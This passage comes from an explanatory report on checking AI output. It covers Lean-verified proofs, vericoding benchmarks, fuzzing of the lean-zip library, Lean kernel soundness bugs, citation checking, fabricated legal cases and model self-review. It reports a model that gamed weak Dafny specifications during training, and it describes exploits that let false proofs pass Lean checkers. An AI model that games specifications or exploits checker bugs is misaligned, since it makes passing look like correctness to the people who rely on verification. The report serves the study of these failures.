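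These checks settle whether the statement follows from the axioms, but people who know both Lean and number theory have to judge whether it is the Riemann hypothesis. Their job was easier here because Mathlib already contained a formal statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that statement in a journal more than a year earlier, so nobody could have shaped it to suit this proof. The third check is still necessary because a library could define its own "zeta function" somewhere in 17 million lines and prove something easy about that. To exclude this, the community wrote a short file that imports only Mathlib and contains the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.

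Readers of other formal proofs often have more to confirm. Xena gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, a^n + b^n is different from c^n. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove the statement would quickly find this mistake. A mistake that weakened the theorem would be worse, because a proof could then succeed. For example, if the statement covered only exponents divisible by 4, Fermat's own short argument for n = 4 would prove it.

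Reading the statement can be a large job. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says that the mathematician Peter Scholze asked the Lean community in 2021 to check a complicated new proof. According to Tan, translating just the statement of its key theorem took a team of experts a month. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, that rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The company Axiom has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition of a group would probably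 make the list incomplete and the theorem false.

Sometimes the formally proved theorem is openly different from the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena's author found that in about 38 of these cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

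Even an accurate formal statement may differ from what people take a headline to mean. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a Lean-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. The official problem has four versions, A to D, and the proof establishes C and D, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. It doesn't cover the case with no outside force. Someone who knows only that a computer checked "the Navier–Stokes proof" can't tell which versions it establishes.

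AI has made formal proofs much faster to write. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's system produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes formalisation took 17 hours. But checking a proof can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at the Fermat code, an ordinary machine ran out of memory, and compiling the code required a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

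### Programs with proofs

Few program specifications have been vetted by experts for as long as the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by giving the model the specification. It defines "vericoding" as writing a program and a proof that the program meets a given formal specification, in contrast to "vibe coding" from a plain-English description.

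In the experiment, the model filled in the program and the proof, and a filter looked for known tricks, such as Lean's "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof. The proof tool then checked the result. If anything failed, the model was given the error messages and tried again, usually with five attempts in all. In September 2025, off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Lean's lower figure is partly to be expected, because Lean leaves more of the proof to its user, but the three sets of tasks also differed. On the narrower task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

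Later work improved on the Lean figure without using a better model. In Tan's thesis of May 2026, a model that simply repaired its errors solved 46.2% of a pilot set from the same benchmark. The same model solved 69.2% when it was used in a system that split each proof into smaller goals and used Lean's messages to guide the search. On a different set, the system solved 7 of 42 tasks that earlier attempts had failed to solve.

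Success is much rarer when the model also has to write the specification. VeriContest, a 2026 benchmark of programming-contest problems, gives the model a description in plain English and requires a suitable specification, a working program and a proof. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) cites 5.5% for GPT-5.5 on one part of the benchmark, the best result published before the paper's own. The paper's system reached 7.8%, though with more attempts at repair. The problems differ from those in the vericoding benchmark, so writing specifications may explain only part of the drop.

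A model can also exploit a weak specification. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their translated specifications by hand and found a few that trivial programs could satisfy. Tan trained a model by rewarding it whenever its work passed Dafny's checks, and the score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but inspection showed that the model was often exploiting gaps in the specifications instead of solving the problems. After Tan removed the weak tasks, a revised training method raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

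### Proofs that leave out the requirement

Vempaty and colleagues measured how often the proof covers the requirement at all. They rebuilt a published system in which a model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny checks it, and a compiler translates accepted programs into Python. Their version used Claude Opus 4.7, which attempted each of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval ten times. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs (99.1%), but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a proof tied to a separately defined specification.

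In Dafny, an "ensures" clause specifies what must be true of a program's result. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no such clause. Dafny still established that these programs were well formed and would finish running, but it proved no general claim about their answers. The system's prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original work, contains examples with expected outputs instead of an "ensures" clause. Dafny assumes during the proof that the program produces those outputs, and tests this only when the program runs.

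Their example is the task "return the maximum of nums", where nums is a list of numbers. In the first version, a specification file contains a strong condition called MaxCorrect, but the program doesn't use it. Dafny therefore has nothing to prove about the result and accepts the program whatever number it returns. In the second version, the program includes MaxCorrect as a guarantee about its result, but the condition requires only that the result be zero or more. Dafny accepts this program too, although it returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

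A simple search for a reference to the specification catches the first fault in under ten milliseconds but misses the second. Catching the second requires testing the condition itself by giving it an answer known to be wrong, such as 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, and checking whether the condition rejects it.

Vempaty and colleagues warn that a specification without a reference isn't necessarily empty. A program for doubling a number might state directly that its result must be 2 × x, which is a valid specification with no reference to a separate file. Conversely, a reference can point to a condition that is always true. But only the 3.4% of accepted programs that had an "ensures" clause without a reference could contain a direct specification like the doubling example. Another 94.7% had no "ensures" clause.

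Nevertheless, 1,270 of the 1,640 programs passed an extended set of tests. If the 15 programs that Dafny rejected count as failures, it accepted 355 of the 370 failing programs, a false acceptance rate of 96%. About 78% of accepted programs passed the tests, compared with 77% of all programs, so Dafny's acceptance was almost no help in judging whether a program worked.

The researchers' own system discards any program whose promise lacks a reference to the specification. On a set of basic Rust problems, every component was verified in 1,080 of 2,080 attempts, but 124 of those 1,080 (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On the VeriContest problems, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Possible causes include weak specifications, mistakes in the translation from Dafny to Rust, and faults in the tests, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

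The system's specifications had problems even when its programs worked. Of the 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) also passed the benchmark's full set of checks, which examine the specification as well. For the rest, the tests were evidence that the program was correct, but the proof provided less assurance than "verified" suggests.

### The lean-zip library

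The lean-zip project did prove a meaningful theorem. AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests, and the agents then proved that, at every compression level, compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. De Moura says the size limit is an accident of how the AI built the proof, and that a human engineer would probably have removed it.

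The theorem is strong, but it doesn't show that lean-zip compresses as zlib does, because it would also hold for a pair of functions that left the data unchanged. Evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, including the tests. The theorem also doesn't cover what happens to a corrupted file that the compressor never produced, the kind an attacker would send.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a 2026 experiment in which a Claude agent attacked the library. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that evidence of verification wouldn't make the agent give up. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to try to make it crash. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the software 105,823,818 times.

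They found no memory errors in the verified application code. Such errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, have caused many security holes in older compression software. Their absence here is partly due to the Lean language itself, whose type rules exclude many such errors before anyone states a theorem.

The attack did find two faults that the proof did not cover. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. An archive's header gives the size of the data inside, and this code requested that much memory without checking the size against the actual file. A 156-byte archive with a header giving a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program handles such a file safely.

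The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, but computers hold such numbers in 64 bits, and a sum too large to fit starts again from zero. For the largest possible n, the runtime therefore reserved only 23 bytes, then let the program read far more data into them. Again, one 156-byte file was enough to trigger the fault. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to then, and a fix was awaiting approval when the author reported the bug.

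To rule out the fault in the archive code, somebody could write a specification, for instance that the code never requests more memory than the file justifies, and prove that the code meets it. But more theorems about lean-zip would not have exposed the runtime bug, because they all assume that the runtime works.

### Bugs in Lean

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits showed how a disagreement between Lean's logic and its compiled code could produce a false theorem. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function that cuts a piece out of a text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. A user could therefore prove in Lean that the piece was empty and, by running the compiled code, that it was not. Anything follows from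 a contradiction, so the company used this one to write a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

This was less serious than it looks, because the bug was not in the kernel. The trick needs the native_decide command, which tells Lean to accept the output of compiled code as fact. Using the command adds an axiom, which appears when someone asks Lean what a theorem depends on. The bogus proof listed four axioms instead of the standard three. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. It could not have helped that proof pass, because the proof depends only on the three standard axioms.

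A July 2026 bug was worse because it was in the kernel. According to de Moura's account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published on 25 July an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. The disproof contained no placeholder for a missing step. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

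According to the release notes in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a malicious proof could use this bug to get any theorem accepted, even under comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs. The separate checker nanoda did not have this bug but had another, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Using two independent checkers protects well against accidental errors, but an attacker who knows a weakness in each can get past both.

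Lean's developers fixed other kernel bugs that summer, some of them found with AI. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports no case of an AI agent exploiting such a bug unless asked to, but people had begun to worry about this as AI-written proofs got longer. Breitner, who works on Lean, responded with con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming set theory is consistent. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. These checks also ran on an exported copy containing only the proof data, so hidden code in Alpöge's files couldn't interfere.

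### Is verified software dependable?

De Moura and the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann expect AI to spread formal verification far beyond the few projects that have been able to afford it. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that, as of 2009, proving the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. For most software, bugs cost less than that much work. If AI writes the proofs, verification becomes worthwhile for more software, and a model's tendency to invent things does little harm because the checker rejects a bad proof and the model tries again. De Moura adds that a model can learn to pass any fixed set of tests without solving the problem, whereas a proof covers every input.

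The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had objected to this kind of hope in 1979. They argued that a programmer who sees the message "VERIFIED" learns that the program is formally correct, but not how dependable it is or what happens outside its working limits. They warned that belief in the proof could tempt designers to remove their safety margins, which would make any failure massive. They also doubted that any real system would ever be verified, because such systems consist largely of patches, user interfaces and error messages that nobody can specify.

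Their prediction about feasibility has held up poorly. People verified seL4 by hand, and AI agents have since produced a verified version of a compression library that real systems use. The objection about dependability has held up much better. Both faults in lean-zip were outside what its proof covered, and in the HumanEval experiment Dafny accepted nearly all the programs without a proof that they did what the user had asked. The evidence for the warning about safety margins is weaker. The archive code in lean-zip lacked a basic safety check, but nobody had verified that code, so confidence in a proof doesn't obviously explain the omission.

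De Moura's claim that nobody can game a proof is true only when the specification is adequate and the checker is sound. Tan's model exploited weak specifications, and the kernel accepted Kumar's false disproof. Weak specifications look like the more lasting problem, since developers can repair a checker for everyone at once, while each new program needs its own specification. Kleppmann acknowledges that the difficulty will shift to specifications, but considers writing one vastly easier than writing a proof by hand. That is plausible for seL4, but models now write many of the proofs, and the VeriContest results suggest that they still often fail to specify what the user wanted.

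For some programs, De Moura suggests writing a slow, simple version that is obviously right and having the AI prove that the fast version always gives the same results. The lean-zip project is doing this for an optimised version of the library. Reading and testing a simple program is easier than judging a page of logical conditions, so more people can take part in the checking. The method works well for compression, sorting or arithmetic, where a simple version exists, but not for a requirement such as having no security holes, where there is no simple version to compare the program with.

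Other requirements depend on facts outside the program. A proof can show that billing software applies its tax rate correctly to every possible invoice, but someone still has to check that the rate matches the law.

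## Checking factual claims against sources

To check most of the dates, tax rates, quotations, court rulings and research findings in a model's answers, someone or something has to look them up. Many AI products already search the web, but much of that searching happens before the model writes, so it provides material for the answer but doesn't check it.

### Searching before and after writing

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. This gives the model facts it never learned in training, such as last week's exchange rate. However, RAG does not compare the finished answer with the passages. The model can misread one, merge two, or add something from its training. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article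 by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools with RAG still "hallucinated", or produced false material, at rates of 17% to 33%.

Citations in an answer don't remove the need to check its claims against the sources. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who traced what happens inside a RAG model. They found that whether the model attaches a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

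Retrieval after writing means searching for evidence for or against each claim in a finished answer. It works best as a fresh search. If the first search returned an outdated web page, the answer may match that page, and comparing the two wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Checking a paragraph step by step

Suppose a model writes this about an imaginary bridge: "The Ostrey Bridge opened in 1931. It replaced a ferry that had sunk two years earlier, killing 14 people. At 410 metres, it was then the longest bridge in the country." A checker could go through five steps:

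1. Split the paragraph into claims that are each true or false on their own.
2. Restore the context that each claim has lost. "It" becomes "the Ostrey Bridge", and "two years earlier" becomes "in 1929".
3. Search for passages that bear on each claim.
4. Judge whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or leave it open.
5. Keep, correct or flag the claim.

| Claim with its context restored | What the search finds | Verdict | Action |
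|---|---|---|---|
| The Ostrey Bridge opened in 1931 | A government record of the opening | Supported | Keep |
| It replaced a ferry | A history of the town | Supported | Keep |
| The ferry sank in 1929 | A newspaper from the next day | Supported | Keep |
| The sinking killed 14 people | 14 in the newspaper, 16 in the later official inquiry | Contradicted | Change to 16 |
| The bridge is 410 metres long | Nothing about its length | Open | Flag |
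| In 1931 it was the country's longest bridge | A survey listing a longer railway bridge | Contradicted | Change to "longest road bridge" |

A checker that stopped after checking the newspaper would have accepted the figure of 14 deaths. The length may well be correct, so deleting it as false would be a mistake. Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also lose information. If the model had written that the town built the bridge because the ferry sank, both events could have happened even if the sinking wasn't the reason for the bridge, so the checker would have to keep the causal link as a separate claim.

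*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compares several tools that automate these steps. SAFE splits an answer into single facts, runs repeated Google searches and judges each fact from the short extracts they return. VeriScore skips unverifiable statements, such as opinions. FactCheck-GPT also writes corrections, and FIRE decides after each search whether to give a verdict or search again. The paper's own tool, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report to restore context, has a model summarise each document it finds, and then queries the document for details that the summary left out.

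### Four questions about a citation

Someone who has "checked the sources" may have answered any of four different questions.

| Question | How to answer it | Can a simple program settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look up the reference and compare the title and names | Usually, if the catalogue is complete |
| Does it contain the quoted words? | Search the full text | Yes, if the program can get the text |
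| Does it support the claim? | Read the relevant passage and compare the meaning | No |
| Is the claim right? | Weigh it against other evidence | No |

A claim can be roughly correct and cite a real source that doesn't support it. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gives the example of a model that put the efficacy of an mRNA vaccine against symptomatic COVID-19 at about 91%. The figure was roughly correct and the model named the right trial, but the reference number it gave leads to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

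A claim can also match its source but be out of date. SciFact, a collection of labeled scientific claims, includes the claim that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The claim is labeled true, and the study behind the label supports it. But an expert who reviewed the label for Huang and colleagues pointed to newer studies with longer follow-up, which report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

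For this reason, *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, instructs its checking model to judge separately whether the cited source supports the claim and whether the claim is true. The model can use other evidence to judge whether the claim is true, but not whether the citation supports it. A source that supports only part of the claim counts as partial support.

A simple program that checks a number by searching for it in the results can be wrong even when it finds an exact match. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines numbers in papers written by AI research agents, whose experiments produce thousands of result entries. Many entries contain the same value for different quantities, so finding 0.84 in the results does not show that 0.84 is the accuracy of the method the sentence describes.

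### Invented court cases

The best-documented failures of the existence check come from courts. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and Avianca argued that the claim was too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for cases that would help. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Kevin Castel listed six nonexistent decisions that the lawyers admitted ChatGPT had generated.

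One fabricated citation was to Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, supposedly a 2019 appeals court ruling. Its docket number and its volume and page in the law reports belonged to other cases, so a program that only checked whether the reference led to something real would have passed it. Comparing the names of the parties would have exposed it.

Schwartz looked for the full text of Varghese, failed to find it and relied on the case anyway. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and was told that it "does indeed exist". According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, Judge Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000.

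The text that ChatGPT produced for Varghese also cited several real cases with the right names and page numbers. One of them, El Al v. Tseng, doesn't contain the words that the text attributed to it, and others don't discuss the legal point at issue. Looking up the names and page numbers would not reveal these errors.

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions involving material that AI made up. Riana Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, lists its categories: fabricated cases, false quotes, misrepresentations of real cases, and overturned cases. These categories closely match the four questions. An overturned ruling exists, contains the words the lawyer quotes, and supports the argument, but is no longer good law.

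Charlotin's database of hallucinations in legal filings had 2,334 cases by November 2026, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. However, according to Charlotin's description, the database tracks court decisions and not the larger number of fake citations in filings, so it misses errors that no judge wrote about. Large institutions still submit invented cases. *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, published by Legal Futures, describes an extradition appeal in which the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, blamed its invented cases on a human failure to verify them.

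### Scoring an answer claim by claim

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) established claim-by-claim scoring for long answers from language models, drawing on earlier work on summaries and fact-checking. It splits an answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. An answer's score is the share of its atomic facts that a chosen source supports, and a model's score is the average over the answers it gives.

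Single sentences were too coarse a unit to score, because the average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 facts and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Scoring facts against a chosen source avoids having to decide what is true in general. Min and colleagues assume that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come close to meeting those conditions. A medical report would be a worse fit, since a wrong dose matters far more than a wrong publication date.

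In the FActScore paper, three systems wrote biographies of 183 people, and paid freelancers checked the facts at about $4 per biography. The freelancers found support for 42.5% of InstructGPT's facts, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which searched the web. ChatGPT's rate fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems were also less accurate towards the end of a biography.

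PerplexityAI's score counts irrelevant facts against the system as well as unsupported ones. The label counts imply that about 12% of its facts lacked support in Wikipedia and another 16% were irrelevant to the person. Min and colleagues examined 30 of the unsupported facts. About 43% contradicted a single sentence in Wikipedia, mostly through a wrong word, date or name. For example, the system called a baseball player "Pitcher of the Year" where Wikipedia had "Pitcher of the Week". For another 23%, the checker had to read a whole page and notice that something was missing, such as a film absent from an actor's page. A search for matching sentences can't find such an absence. Another 10% were mistakes by the human checkers.

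Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that estimates a model's score with an error below 2%. This is accurate enough for comparing models, but it is weaker evidence that any particular claim was judged correctly, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts cancel out in an average. The score also doesn't count omissions, so a model can raise it by writing only a few safe sentences.

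### How often citations fail

Search has improved since 2023, but models still often cite sources that don't support their statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* summarises a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, who tested seven models and found that between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. The figure for whole responses is much higher partly because a single unsupported statement means that a response is not fully supported.

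In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked only whether the cited web addresses work. They counted an address as invented if it didn't load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy, so a real page that had gone offline without being archived would also count. By this measure, eight models with web search invented 4.8% of 7,839 addresses. Two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invented 10.7% of 15,430. Google's agent produced most of those, inventing 13.3% of its addresses, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's. These products date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

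A small program can remove most of these errors. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line tool that tests each link, and let three models use it while answering 435 questions. They report that the share of links that failed to load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The GPT-5.1 result looks too favourable, since the paper also classes 1.8% of that model's final links as probably invented. Another 10% to 20% of links remained unclassified because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already rejected.

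A working link doesn't show that the cited paper supports the claim. In Jeong's test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, only 0.7% of 4,863 citations failed to lead to a real paper. Among the rest, 15.9% led to a paper that didn't support the claim, according to one model acting as judge, or 10.6% according to another. No medical experts have confirmed either figure. If the rates hold across the whole set, checking only that the papers exist would catch about 34 bad citations and miss between 500 and 800. Jeong suggests that a wrong paper may do more harm than an invented one because a reader who follows the link finds a real paper.

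Some of these errors arise as information passes between the parts of a research system. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced mistakes through three open systems in which several agents search, summarise and write. Most of the agents made many mistakes, but those that summarised a single document did not. In the two systems with stronger models, the main problem was the coordinating agent, which attached claims to the wrong sources.

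Models can also catch such errors when they have the cited paper to read. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a system that writes and checks scientific papers, and tests its citation auditor by pointing some citations at the wrong paper. For example, a sentence on robust loss functions cited a paper on a different technique, loss correction. The auditor flagged every planted error in three runs and raised no false alarms on the untouched citations. Planted errors may be easier to spot than those that models make on their own.

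### Experts as the answer key

All these error rates depend on people correctly judging which claims are supported. Freelancers using Wikipedia can do this well enough for biographies. *DeepFact*, published in March 2026, shows that human checking is unreliable for research reports, even when specialists do it.

Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. The students wrote research questions in their own specialities, AI agents produced reports, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. They labelled about 40 claims per report. The researchers hid claims with known answers among these, and students had to do well on them to receive full payment. The final test set has 621 claims from 15 reports, including 143 with known answers. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of those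 143, such as swapping the findings of two cited papers or changing "one in 1,000" bacterial cells to "one in 300". The other 23 were correct.

The experts labelled only 60.8% of the 143 claims correctly, whereas marking every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. They must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 planted errors, or 27% of them. Huang and colleagues attribute this to fading attention and the amount of work, since a single claim can take hours to check and a report can contain hundreds. Adding a second expert helped little in their pilot study, because someone from even a slightly different speciality tended to defer to the first.

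Their alternative, "audit-then-score", treats each label as open to revision:

1. The benchmark stores every claim with its current label and the reasons for it.
2. A new verifier, the challenger, judges all the claims.
3. Where it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
4. An auditor, who may be a person or a model, compares the two sets of reasons and changes the label if the challenger's are stronger.
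5. The accepted changes create a new version of the benchmark, and only then does the challenger get its score.

The same experts audited three challenger agents in turn: a general-purpose agent running on GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval on GPT-4.1, and DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5. They knew that they and the agents could be wrong, but not how good each agent was. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first audit, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third. By then, they were accepting at most 13 of the planted errors.

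The experts did more than copy the agents. In the first audit, experts switched to the correct answer in 80% of the cases where they had been wrong and the agent was right, and switched to the wrong answer in about one in six of the cases where the reverse was true. The study had no comparison group that rechecked disputed claims without the agent's evidence, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time. The three audits took about a third of the more than 400 hours that experts spent on the whole benchmark.

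Huang and colleagues then used the revised labels to compare automatic checkers, all running on GPT-4.1. The paper reports precision instead of false acceptance rates, so the rates below are approximate, calculated from its other figures.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | about 20% | negligible |
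| FIRE | 58.5% | 58% | about 41% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | about 77% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89% | about 44% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one at a time | 83.4% | 88% | about 24% | $1.16 |

SAFE rejects most of the correct claims because the evidence for a research finding is often spread across a document and doesn't appear in a search extract. GPT-Researcher, a research agent repurposed as a checker, makes the opposite mistake and accepts sources that are merely on the same topic as the claim. When it approves a claim, the odds that the claim is supported rise by a factor of only about 1.3, compared with 3.7 for DeepFact-Eval. Checking a 200-claim report with DeepFact-Eval would cost about $232 one claim at a time, or $42 in groups of ten.

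### Can a revisable benchmark drift?

If verifiers can change the labels used to score them, the labels may come to reflect the verifiers' habits. For instance, a challenger that relies on certain journals could gradually turn the benchmark into a test of agreement with those journals. The comparison above is open to this objection because two of the three challengers that helped revise the labels were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the tool that ranked first.

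Huang and colleagues acknowledge the risk and propose several safeguards. The hidden claims keep their known answers, so falling accuracy on them would be a warning. A challenger can trigger an audit only if it beats the current benchmark on those claims. Once changes affect more than 5% of the labels, human experts review them again. Every score must be reported with its benchmark version, and a public log records the changes. The team also tried accepting a revision only when a human and a model auditor agreed. This raised accuracy in the second audit from 86% to 88% but lowered it in the third from 90.9% to 90.2%, because it blocked some good corrections along with the bad ones.

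The hidden claims are the most useful of these safeguards because challengers cannot change their answers by arguing. No rival checker beat DeepFact-Eval on them, which suggests that its lead does not come only from labels that favor it. But most of the hidden claims are planted errors with clear answers. Labels would be more likely to drift on claims where the literature conflicts, and they could do so while accuracy on the hidden claims stayed high. The expert reviews cover such disputed claims better, although the planned updates rely mainly on model auditors between reviews.

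Results on other benchmarks are partly reassuring. DeepFact-Eval matched 84.6% of the labels in a SciFact sample of 188 claims, and the team's estimate of its accuracy rose to 94.7% after experts reviewed the disagreements. Some of the original labels were plainly wrong. For example, the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer was labeled true, based on a study whose finding of no convincing link applied only to the gene's common variants. However, reviewing only the disagreements can raise a checker's estimated accuracy but never lower it, because nobody looks for cases where the checker and the label are both wrong.

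Audit-then-score also misses errors that the expert and the agent share, since only a disagreement triggers an audit. In the first round, both were wrong on 11.2% of the hidden claims, and the audit corrected none of them. A later challenger can still expose such an error if it doesn't make the same mistake, but different models often make the same mistakes.

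## Checking by the same model or another model

Asking a language model to check an answer takes as little as one extra request and works on almost any text, which makes it the easiest check to add to a product. The checker may be the model that wrote the answer or a different one. Without tools such as a search engine, it has only the question, the answer and what it learned in training.

### Asking a model to review its answer

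In the simplest procedure, the model answers a question, reviews its answer for serious problems, and then answers again with the review in its context. It gets no new information beyond a hint that its draft might be wrong.

In 2023, asking a model to review its own answers usually made them worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. Wrong options in that test often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to look for problems may push it to switch to one of them.

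Huang, Chen and colleagues traced the gains from self-correction reported in earlier papers to flaws in the experiments. Some researchers had used the correct answers to stop the reviewing as soon as the model was right, so a review could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with that help, but fell to 75.1% after one review without it. Another team had given the model a vague first instruction and a clearer one at the review stage. When Huang, Chen and colleagues put the clear instruction first, the model scored 81.8 on that team's writing task with a single request, and self-correction then reduced the score to 75.1.

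Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, cite a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues that also found the benefits of self-correction overstated. They tried the procedure on five newer models. It worked best on Boolean satisfiability problems, in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. As with Sudoku, a solution is much easier to check than to find. Self-review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

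The gains on expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam were smaller and are harder to interpret. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, even though it changed more than three quarters of its right answers. Its score rose only because it had so many wrong answers to change. If every question had five options, replacing each first answer with a different one at random would score about 22%, so this rise is very weak evidence that the model recognised its mistakes. The much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected its answers to 10.6% of the questions and changed right answers to wrong ones on 9.3%. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models gain less because they already correct themselves while reasoning towards a first answer.

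### Comparing repeated samples

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced a method in which the model works through a problem several times from scratch and a program takes the most common final answer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this should help because different lines of correct reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones.

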